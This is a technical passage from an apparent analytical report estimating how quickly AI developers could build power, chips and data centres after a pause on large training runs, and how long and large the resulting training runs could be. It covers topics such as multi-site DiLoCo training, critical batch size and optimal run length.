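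xAI's method of renting mobile turbines is the quickest, but there are few to rent. In mid-2025 its main supplier, Solaris, owned about 600 megawatts of turbines, and some 400 of those were already serving xAI. If half a dozen developers came out of a pause on the same day and all wanted mobile turbines, most would have to wait for new ones.

The method also depends on tolerant regulators. Mississippi lets trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without a permit. Cleanview counted 59 of them at the Colossus 2 power plant in May 2026, with a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Civil rights and environmental groups had sued in April and then asked a court to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

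### Chips and the factories behind them

Chip supply limits how much computing power all developers together can add. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, produced one to two million H100s in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s.

TSMC can raise output by putting new machines into an existing factory. The machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installation and tuning bring the total to about two years. A new factory takes about three years to build, going by TSMC's plans for Arizona, plus time for planning and permits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside it, and a packaging plant to join the two. Memory and packaging each depend on specialised production lines with limited capacity, so extra processors don't help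 if either is short.

Hourly chip prices rose 30% early in 2026, which suggests that supply was tight. SpaceX is planning a chip-making venture called Terafab with Tesla and Intel, partly to protect itself against shortages. SpaceX's prospectus mentions only a general framework agreed with Tesla, with no specific projects or dates settled, so estimates of chip supply for the next few years shouldn't include Terafab.

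How soon a developer can get chips after a pause depends more on how much chip factories are already producing than on how fast they can expand. If the factories have been running at full speed for customers who only want to use finished models, a returning developer can outbid those customers and have chips in perhaps half a year. If demand has fallen and manufacturers have switched to other products, the developer may wait closer to the two years that a factory upgrade takes.

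### The delays of 2026

Plans for new data centres often slip. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects due that year, totalling 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30–50% of them to run late, and that some might never open. TechSpot reports that only about 5 gigawatts were under construction and gives electrical equipment and power as the main constraints. The other 11 gigawatts showed no sign of building work. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026), so hardly any of those 11 gigawatts could have opened in 2026.

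Sites already under construction are delayed too, but usually by months. SynMax's satellite data pointed to possible delays at about 40% of American sites due in 2026, and the Tom's Hardware article *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* puts those delays at more than three months. The companies denied being behind schedule. In Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the estimated opening of the last two buildings at Abilene moved from July to November 2026.

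By September the obstacles included shortages of skilled workers as well as equipment, and local opposition was threatening even projects backed by big technology companies. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of capacity will come online as planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) mentions opposition to the Michigan site and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, the planned location of another Stargate site. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline that a third site needs.

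Money has been less of a problem so far. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But it had calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow more or issue new shares. A long pause could make lenders more cautious, because nobody would have sold a new, larger model for years. Epoch AI expects that even without a pause, investors will expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step.

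A cancelled plan doesn't always mean lost capacity. When OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The cancellation should lower estimates of the compute available for OpenAI's next training run, but it hardly changes the world's total compute.

An estimator could reasonably assume that sites that already have roofs and power equipment will open within a few months of their stated dates, and that about half the capacity that is still only planned will be late or never be built. Forecasters can also overestimate delays. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than it now does.

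### What an emergency effort could shorten

A government that feared losing a race might treat the end of a pause as an emergency. Epoch AI thinks an "AI Manhattan Project" with enormous upfront spending could shorten lead times further, but doesn't estimate by how much.

Permits would be the easiest to speed up, since a government can change its own rules. They can already be quick where officials are willing. For example, Texas approved Crusoe's 360-megawatt gas plant six days after the application. Public money would also remove the pause between expansions while investors check their returns.

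Construction is harder to speed up. Abilene's first two buildings took a year from the start of vertical construction, even with thousands of people working around the clock. A government could send more workers, but skilled ones are scarce, and crews can't fit out a building until its roof is on.

The quickest way to get power and chips for a new cluster would be to divert them from other users. A government could give one project every available turbine and transformer, order a utility to serve it before other customers, and reserve months of chip output for it. That might produce one very large cluster quickly, at the expense of all the others. Increasing the total supply of turbines or chips would require larger factories, and a government can't use emergency powers to get the machines for those factories immediately.

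Building a gigawatt site in about a year seems possible with full priority, because xAI took less than 16 months without such powers. Three months seems possible only if the building and power supply already exist. Larger sites would take longer. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in a report on AI infrastructure that the United States will probably need to be able to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years to stay at the forefront. That is more than twice the planned size of any site on Epoch AI's list, so an emergency programme to build one would probably begin with empty land.

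### Building during the pause

A developer that is free to build during the pause can do most of the waiting before the pause ends. It can buy land, join the queue for a grid connection, order transformers and put up the buildings. It can even leave the buildings empty and buy chips just before the pause ends, when they are faster for the price.

Buildings without chips are also much cheaper than full ones. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. At $9–11 billion per gigawatt, a typical building and its power connection cost very roughly a quarter to two-fifths as much as a complete site. If chips take half a year to arrive and installation takes up to three months more, a prepared gigawatt site could be running six to nine months after the developer orders the chips. Without preparation, the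 developer might have its first 100 to 250 megawatts after 8 to 16 months and the full gigawatt after 15 to 30 months.

That still leaves a delay of at least half a year for any capacity without chips. A developer could avoid even this delay by installing chips during the pause and using them to serve customers until training is legal again. That works only if enough customers pay for the compute and the pause doesn't restrict hardware.

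Few companies would spend $10 billion on empty buildings without some idea of when they could use them, and a utility may not want to reserve hundreds of megawatts for a customer that isn't using any power. How soon new clusters are ready therefore depends heavily on how much warning developers get. If a law sets the end date years ahead, they have reason to start building about two years before it, but if a court strikes the law down without warning, many will start looking for power only after the ruling.

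## How much compute one training run can use

A country's compute is spread across many buildings, most of which can't easily work together on the same model. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, measure a nation's AI power partly by its total zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10^21 operations per second). That total works as a measure of capacity to serve customers, because chips in Ohio and Texas can handle different people's requests without exchanging data. During training, however, chips must exchange results every few seconds, so the national total is a poor guide to the largest model the country could train.

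Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest data centres at about 300,000 H100e each, less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the time. Colossus 2 is now five times that size, but it still holds only a few per cent of the world's stock, which has also grown. To train a model across several sites, a developer has to divide the work so that distant chips rarely need to exchange data.

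### Splitting one model across many chips

In each step of pretraining, the chips run a batch of text, typically millions of tokens, forward through the model's layers. They then work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, a list of suggested changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The chips apply these changes and start on the next batch. Each step builds on the one before, so a delay in one part of the cluster can hold up the rest.

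*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work, which differ mainly in what the chips must send each other.

| Method | What each group of chips holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model and a share of the batch | The gradient, about two numbers per parameter | Once per step |
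| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Intermediate results for each token | At each handover between groups, forwards and backwards |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results of each multiplication | Several times per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Intermediate results for each token | At most layers |

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of many sub-networks instead of the whole model.

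Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle, because the last group of chips has to wait for the first pieces of the batch to reach it. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share in a simple pipeline is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With eight groups, chips are idle 47% of the time if the batch is cut into eight pieces and 11% if it is cut into 56. Better schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they also need many pieces, and chips process small pieces less efficiently.

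Developers combine the methods because splitting the work in several ways moves less data than splitting it very finely in one way. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified calculation, a cluster that grows sixteenfold does best with twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline groups and four times as many chips sharing each layer.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so it mostly stays inside a rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a description of its new training sites, lists link speeds of 1.8 terabytes per second between the 72 chips in a rack, but only 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second between chips in different racks. Data parallelism needs the fewest exchanges, so it is the natural choice between buildings and between cities.

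### From site power to run size

Suppose first that a developer trains at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study from October 2025, has the figures needed to convert power into run size. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, and other computing equipment adds a tenth, for 145 kilowatts in all. Each chip has a peak speed of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision and half that at 16-bit. For one gigawatt of computing equipment, the conversion at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation goes as follows:

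- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 145 = 6,900 racks, or about 500,000 chips
- 500,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 = 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP per second at peak
- 40% of that = 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second in practice
- 5 × 10^20 × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) = 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP

So a gigawatt gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, eight times the training compute of Grok 4. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling, Epoch AI's overhead of 35% lowers this to 2.9 × 10^27. Training at 8-bit precision and 30% utilisation would instead raise the 4 × 10^27 figure to 5.8 × 10^27. An estimate that doesn't state the training precision and whether the power includes cooling can therefore be off by a factor of two, even with no uncertainty in its inputs.

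The same arithmetic applied to actual sites gives the following 90-day runs, again at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Site | Computing capacity (H100e) | 90-day run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.3 million | 9 × 10^26 | 2 times |
| Abilene | 1.0 million | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 4.6 × 10^27 | 9 times |
| Hyperion (expected January 2028) | 3.7 million | 1.1 × 10^28 | 23 times |

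A training run on the trend would use nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, so Colossus 2 could only just complete one in under 90 days. But the capacity of the largest site grows more slowly than the compute used by the largest runs. After three years, the largest site would have about 35 times its present capacity, and a 90-day run on the trend would need about three sites of that size.

A ban on large training runs could widen the gap. Developers build giant single sites largely for training, and if they were only allowed to serve customers, they could put new chips wherever power is easiest to get. The total compute stock could then keep growing at its old pace while the largest site hardly grows.

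### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest training runs that power supplies would allow by 2030. A single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A network of sites with 2 to 45 gigawatts would support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

These ranges look high next to the conversion above. Epoch AI estimated 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a five-gigawatt site, while the conversion gives about 2 × 10^28. Epoch AI assumed a run of over 300 days, which accounts for a factor of more than three. The rest of the difference comes from 8-bit precision and the more efficient chips it expected in 2030. Applying the 2024 ranges to a three-month run on present chips would overestimate its compute about tenfold.

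Single sites have reached the low end of the projected power range earlier than expected. When Epoch AI made its estimate, a frontier run took about 27 megawatts and gigawatt sites were only plans. It is less certain that sites will reach the high end. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach less than half of that level in 2028, but Crusoe says it designed a campus in Wyoming to expand to 10 gigawatts.

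Training compute has also begun to grow faster. Epoch AI assumed fourfold growth a year and judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. At fivefold growth a year from 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the largest run would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

### When more chips stop helping

Even at one site with unlimited power, adding more chips to a training run eventually brings smaller returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a theoretical model and simulations to estimate where this happens, because nobody could run the experiment.

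An H100 chip can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To avoid sitting idle, it has to reuse each number many times, which requires blocks of at least about 900 by 900 numbers. Spreading a model over more chips gives each of them a smaller block, and eventually they spend more time fetching data than calculating. They can also end up spending more time exchanging data over the network than calculating, because the data each chip must exchange doesn't shrink as fast as its share of the calculation.

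A bigger batch would give every chip more to do, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient, so the additional work is mostly wasted.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that in a three-month run on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The lower threshold is only about five times the size of an on-trend run today. A leap after a three-year pause would mean a run of roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP, well above both thresholds.

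Past that point, more chips still help, but each one adds less. Utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. A developer with plenty of chips might accept that loss of efficiency.

Delay sets a harder limit, because adding chips can't raise it. In the model, a network has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs four multiplications in strict sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Starting a multiplication and passing on its result takes at least 9 microseconds. A training step therefore lasts at least 3.6 milliseconds, and about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens a step, the network can be trained on about 9 quadrillion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a network of about 430 trillion parameters, and training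 it takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both results depend heavily on the batch size. In the formula for the delay limit, run size grows with the square of the batch, and 4 million tokens now looks small. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, which would raise the limit about 250-fold for an ordinary model. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, which cuts the gain in the same formula to about fourteenfold. Under a more aggressive rule for enlarging batches, utilisation starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 instead of 2 × 10^28, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic.

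The hardware assumptions are dated as well. The simulated servers join eight chips with fast links, while current racks join 72. If links that fast connected every H100 in the cluster, utilisation would stay high up to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Newer chips also calculate faster and so need more data per second, which offsets some of the gain. The model leaves out chip failures, a serious omission for clusters of a million chips.

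The delay limit hardly matters for a run after a pause of a few years, since even the original estimate is 40 times larger than an on-trend run after three years, but the loss of utilisation might. Anyone who assumes 40% utilisation for a run above 10^29 FLOP should have some reason to think the network is much better than the simulated one.

### Joining sites with fibre

Developers will probably run short of power at one site before they reach either limit. Microsoft has prepared for this by linking its Atlanta site, which started up in October 2025, to its sister site in Wisconsin over a dedicated fibre network, so that the two can train one model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reason for placing them so far apart. The company expanded its fibre by more than a quarter in a year and also repurposed lines it had bought long before. The network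 also connects older supercomputers.

In its two announcements, Microsoft did not name a model trained across the two sites or give the utilisation achieved, so they are better evidence of construction than of performance. Google, by contrast, has split the training of a named model, Gemini 2.5, between several buildings, which Epoch AI thinks were close together. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method over a longer distance by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

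Epoch AI's 2025 study describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Each would sit next to an existing gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they would have 10 gigawatts of power and 3.7 million chips, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision.

The sites would use data parallelism and combine their gradients after every batch. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which the sites would process in 4.8 seconds. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the gradient would take longer, because at 16 bits per parameter it is more than a petabit (a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits per second would carry it in 190 milliseconds. In total, these exchanges would add at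 most 5% to the length of the run.

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

The weakest assumption is again the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. At half the batch size, the sites would have to synchronise twice as often, and the delay would grow from 5% to 10%, which is still tolerable. Getting permits for fibre across many states and dealing with the extra points of failure are probably harder problems than the delay. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get the power.

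A developer could lay the fibre between its data centres during a pause for a tiny fraction of the price of the chips. If it waits until the pause ends, the data centres may be ready before the fibre that lets them share a training run.

### Synchronising less often

Sites without such links can still share a run if they exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then measures how much the parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average as if it were a gradient to update the shared model, and repeat. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent by a factor of 500.

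A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues. This removes the peaks in traffic and, combined with 4-bit numbers, cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the quality of the merged update as the method's central weakness. Drawing on experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much training compute as one site to produce an equally good model. If this factor grows by the same proportion with each doubling of the number of sites, it is about 1.15 for two sites, 1.3 for four and 1.8 for 23.

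Google's results from April 2026 are more encouraging. In its new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, sites don't wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In benchmark tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training.

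*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters, with the chips in eight separate groups, and found about equal scores at each size. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another method that sends less data.

Equal scores don't quite rule out the 1.5-fold loss. A model trained with a third less compute is only slightly worse, and small benchmark differences are hard to distinguish from noise. In Google's tests, the average text score for conventional training alone ranged from 69.7 to 70.1 depending on the simulated hardware failures. The evidence for eight sites is compatible with anything from no loss to a 1.5-fold loss.

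The bigger doubt is scale, because Google's longest comparison used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much. The largest pretraining runs over the ordinary internet that Epoch AI found in late 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and included Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't stop such runs from growing much larger, but that their organisers won't gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. Large developers have the compute, and they would be connecting a few big sites, which is easier than connecting thousands of small ones.

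For very large clusters, loose coupling might even raise the useful output. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of that size and found that a conventional run spent 58% of its time on useful work, even though it could drop failed chips and continue. With the chips split into eight decoupled groups, the figure was 88%. At 2.4 million chips, it was 40% for the conventional run and 86% for sixteen groups. The failure rate was deliberately set high, so the advantage would probably be smaller in an actual cluster.

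The same team also added chips to runs already under way. When they doubled the number of groups for half of the work, training time fell by 25%, the maximum possible. The conventional run was no faster, because reorganising the cluster used up the time saved. The model was small, with 2 billion parameters, but if the result holds at scale, a developer could start training on the day a pause ends and add new sites as they open.

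### Reinforcement learning travels better

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because most of the work is generating the model's attempts at each task. A site that only generates attempts needs a copy of the model and a list of tasks, and it sends back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

The writing sites can also use an older copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, so they can keep working while a new one arrives. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes about 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second.

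Prime Intellect demonstrated this with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters. More than 800 scattered machines generated the attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the parameters. At the same ratio, a frontier developer with a tightly connected cluster of one million H100e could use another four million elsewhere.

This matters most after a pause in which developers could only run models for customers, because they could use those chips for reinforcement learning long before they could link them together for pretraining. The first large jump after the pause might therefore be in post-training.

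### Chips that fit badly

Clusters built to serve customers may lack the network that pretraining needs. A copy of a finished model fits on a small number of chips, so the owner can save money on the connections between racks. Microsoft contrasts an ordinary data centre, which runs millions of separate applications, with its Atlanta site, where every chip connects to every other to work on one job. The owner could install the missing switches and cables later, but until then the site can contribute only small, separate groups of chips to a training run. Sites built for training and later switched to serving customers don't have this problem.

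A stock built up over several years also contains chips of different speeds. In conventional training the fast ones wait for the slow ones. A developer can give slower sites a smaller share of each batch, but mixing chips within one copy of the model is harder, because each chip has to finish its piece on time and have enough memory for it.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models on a mix of two generations of Google's chips. The fastest and slowest groups of chips differed in speed by 18%, plus some random variation. When every group waited for the others, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time. Flexible waiting raised this to 100%, and the model was about as good. Chips from before and after a long pause would differ by far more than 18%, since a GB200 is already 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

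How much compute a developer loses by leaving older chips out of a training run depends on how fast capacity grows during the pause. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only 15% of the total, and the developer can use them to serve customers instead. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, they make up 44%, so the developer would have to include them or accept a much smaller run.

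### From compute stock to usable compute

A developer's pretraining compute is limited by how many chips it can take off other work and how many it has at sites that can train together. Its usable compute is the smaller of these two amounts, divided by a factor that accounts for any efficiency lost by joining sites. This factor is 1 for a single site and about 1.05 for sites linked by very fast fibre. For sites that synchronise rarely, it is up to 1.15 for two sites, 1.3 for four and 1.5 for eight.

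Suppose a developer has a stock of 7 million H100e, the size forecast for OpenAI at the end of 2026, and can free half of them, but its largest site has only one million. A run at that site uses 14% of the stock and reaches 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer can join four training sites with a total of 3 million H100e, it has the equivalent of 2.3 million (33% of the stock) if the sites synchronise rarely, or nearly 2.9 million (41%) if fast fibre connects them.

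Without information about particular sites, 15% is a sensible figure for a developer confined to one site and 40% for one with a working network between sites. A company with fewer chips overall can do better than that. Colossus 2 gives SpaceXAI more chips in one place than OpenAI has at Abilene, although OpenAI has more chips in total. Reinforcement learning depends much less on how many chips can train together, so the developer may be able to use nearly all the compute it frees.

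Several companies share a country's total compute, so estimating the size of one run from that total also requires estimating one company's share. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that the leading company might hold 33% of American AI data-centre capacity and devote 80% of that to one run, or 26% of the total. The 33% figure has held up fairly well. OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, which is 22–29% of the American total if all its chips are in the United States and the country has half the world's capacity.

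The 80% looks too high, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. If the figure is 15–40% instead, the largest run could use about 3–12% of the country's compute. A government could raise that share by pooling every company's chips, but only to the extent that it could also connect their sites.

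## How long a training run must last

With a given amount of usable compute, a developer can make a run larger by training for longer, but the model arrives later. Adding compute can shorten the months of training but not eliminate them, because much of the work has to happen in order.

### Steps that follow one another

The 23-site run that Epoch AI sketched would take about 1.8 million sequential steps over 100 days. Extra chips can shorten such a run by splitting the same batch more finely, until they spend too much time waiting for data. They can also process a bigger batch, which reduces the number of steps the model needs, but only up to a statistical limit.

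The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient that all the data would give. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch roughly doubles the progress made in a step. In a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, and doubling it again mostly repeats the same information. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a relation between the number of steps S and the number of training examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

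**(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1**

Smin is the minimum number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, using very large batches. Emin is the minimum number of examples needed, using very small batches. The critical batch size, Bcrit, is Emin divided by Smin. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. For any batch size B, the number of steps is S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B) and the number of examples is E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit).

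Suppose a model needs at least 20 trillion tokens and has a critical batch size of 40 million tokens. Training then takes at least 500,000 steps. If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes the same time, say five seconds.

| Batch (tokens) | Relative number of chips | Steps | Tokens | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 2.5 million | 25 trillion | 145 days |
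| 40 million | 4 | 1 million | 40 trillion | 58 days |
| 160 million | 16 | 625,000 | 100 trillion | 36 days |
| 640 million | 64 | 531,000 | 340 trillion | 31 days |

The run in the last row uses 64 times as many chips as the run in the first and nearly 14 times as much computation, but still takes more than a fifth as long. No batch size can shorten the run to less than 29 days unless each step becomes faster.

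### Batch sizes for large language models

The 2018 experiments covered image recognition, games and small language models. Later work has mostly confirmed that the critical batch exists, but has revised the explanation of what makes it grow. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found the same with a different set-up. In both studies, the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data (exponents of 0.47 and 0.46).

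By the usual rule, a developer that increases a run's compute 125-fold makes both the model and the dataset about 11 times larger. The critical batch size grows only about threefold, so the run needs about 3.6 times as many steps. It also takes about 3.6 times as long, unless the developer can make each step faster than before even though the model is 11 times larger.

The absolute numbers are much less certain than the exponents. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 41 million tokens for 20 trillion tokens of data, but it comes from runs on tens of billions of tokens at most. They also define the critical batch as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. With a threshold of 100% more data, the 2018 relation converts their 41 million to about 200 million. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares formulas for the optimal batch, the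 one that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. At 20 trillion tokens, Schaipp's own formula gives about 22 million and an earlier one from DeepSeek gives about 120 million.

The 2018 relation also implies that the smallest possible batch always uses data best, but very small batches are known to do worse in practice. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure when the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in each step, stays constant for most of the run, as is now common. At first, larger batches needed more data to reach the same performance, but later they needed less. The models had at most a billion parameters, but the result suggests that large batches late in a run waste less data than the relation predicts.

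Developers can use this by starting with a small batch and enlarging it as training proceeds. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch at many points while training two models. At each point, they continued training from a saved copy for two billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest that did not worsen the result. The critical batch was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By doubling the batch twice during training, they trained a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps with a slightly better result.

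The choice of optimiser, the formula that turns a gradient into changes to the parameters, also affects how large a batch can be. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia compared the standard optimiser, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and a modified SOAP. Models trained with AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond 25 million tokens, while those trained with the newer optimisers kept their quality at up to 100 million. The models were mixtures of experts, which can use larger batches because each expert sees only a small part of the batch. The largest runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

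A developer can't multiply its old batch size by ten and keep the other settings. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to larger batches in language modelling, and 648 in image classification. No single rule worked well in both. The ranking of optimisers also changed with batch size. SOAP was the best of five at up to a million tokens per batch but only third at two million, even after they retuned everything. These were tiny runs, but a team that has trained nothing large for three years would face the same tuning problem at a scale where it can't run hundreds of trials.

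These studies put the minimum length of a very large pretraining run at weeks rather than months, if developers have unlimited chips and accept a good deal of waste. Frontier runs last longer because developers' chips are limited. When developers get more chips, they usually train a larger model instead of training the same model faster.

### When waiting beats training

A run can also be too long. A developer that starts today is largely committed to today's chips and methods, and a rival that starts six months later with better ones may finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a formula.

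Suppose the compute a developer can obtain grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts at time s and ends at a fixed deadline T then yields an amount proportional to

**exp(gs) × (T − s)**

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to s is exp(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1], which is zero when T − s = 1/g, so the best length is 1/g years. If obtainable compute grows fourfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the best run lasts 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. At fivefold growth, it lasts 7.5 months.

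Total training compute changes slowly around the ideal run length. At fourfold annual growth, a developer that trains for only the last three months before the deadline still gets two-thirds of the compute of the ideal run. It can use the five and a half months it saves for experiments, so it may well prefer the shorter run.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the best length for a training run is 3.6 years if the only improvement is in chips per dollar, 1.2 years if algorithms also improve, and 6.5 months if budgets rise as well. But a developer that can add newly bought chips during a run doesn't have to wait for its budget to grow. A May 2026 update puts the best length in that case at 10.2 months.

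Developers may not reason this way. Few have a fixed deadline, and those that rent a small part of a large cloud can use many chips for a short time instead. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* finds that the lengths of past runs fit all the theory's upper limits except the shortest, but that the data don't support the theory's account of how developers decide. The formula is therefore better for estimating the maximum length of a run than for predicting its actual length.

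### Run length after a pause

When a pause is lifted, a large stock of compute becomes available in one day and then grows much more slowly. The jump is over before training starts, so it gives the developer no reason to wait, and g is the slower rate that follows. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the formula gives a run of 12.6 months. At 2.2-fold, which Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's stock in 2025, it gives 15 months. Both are longer than a year, so a developer that wants the biggest possible model within a year should start on the first day and train until the deadline.

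Faster progress in training methods, by contrast, favors shorter runs. During a pause, researchers may build up years of ideas that they can't test at scale, and the first months of experiments afterward could improve training quickly. A run started on the first day would then be stuck with outdated methods. If methods became nine times as efficient per year for a while and chips kept improving at their usual pace, the best run would last less than five months.

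The table shows how long a run should be to get closest to the no-pause trend. It uses the earlier case of a three-year pause, after which a developer can use 35 times as much compute as in its last run. Sizes are relative to that last run, which is assumed to have taken three months, and no chips are added during a run.

| Length of run | Size reached | No-pause trend at the finish | Shortfall |
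|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 143 | 12-fold |
| 3 months | 35 | 187 | 5.3-fold |
| 6 months | 70 | 280 | 4.0-fold |
| 7.5 months | 87 | 342 | 3.9-fold |
| 12 months | 140 | 625 | 4.5-fold |

Training for longer closes part of the gap at first, but after 7.5 months the trend grows faster than the run. That length is again 1/g, where g is now the rate for the trend's fivefold annual growth. If the developer adds chips during the run as its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the best length rises to about 11 months and the shortfall drops to 2.7-fold, so a longer run alone still doesn't close the gap.

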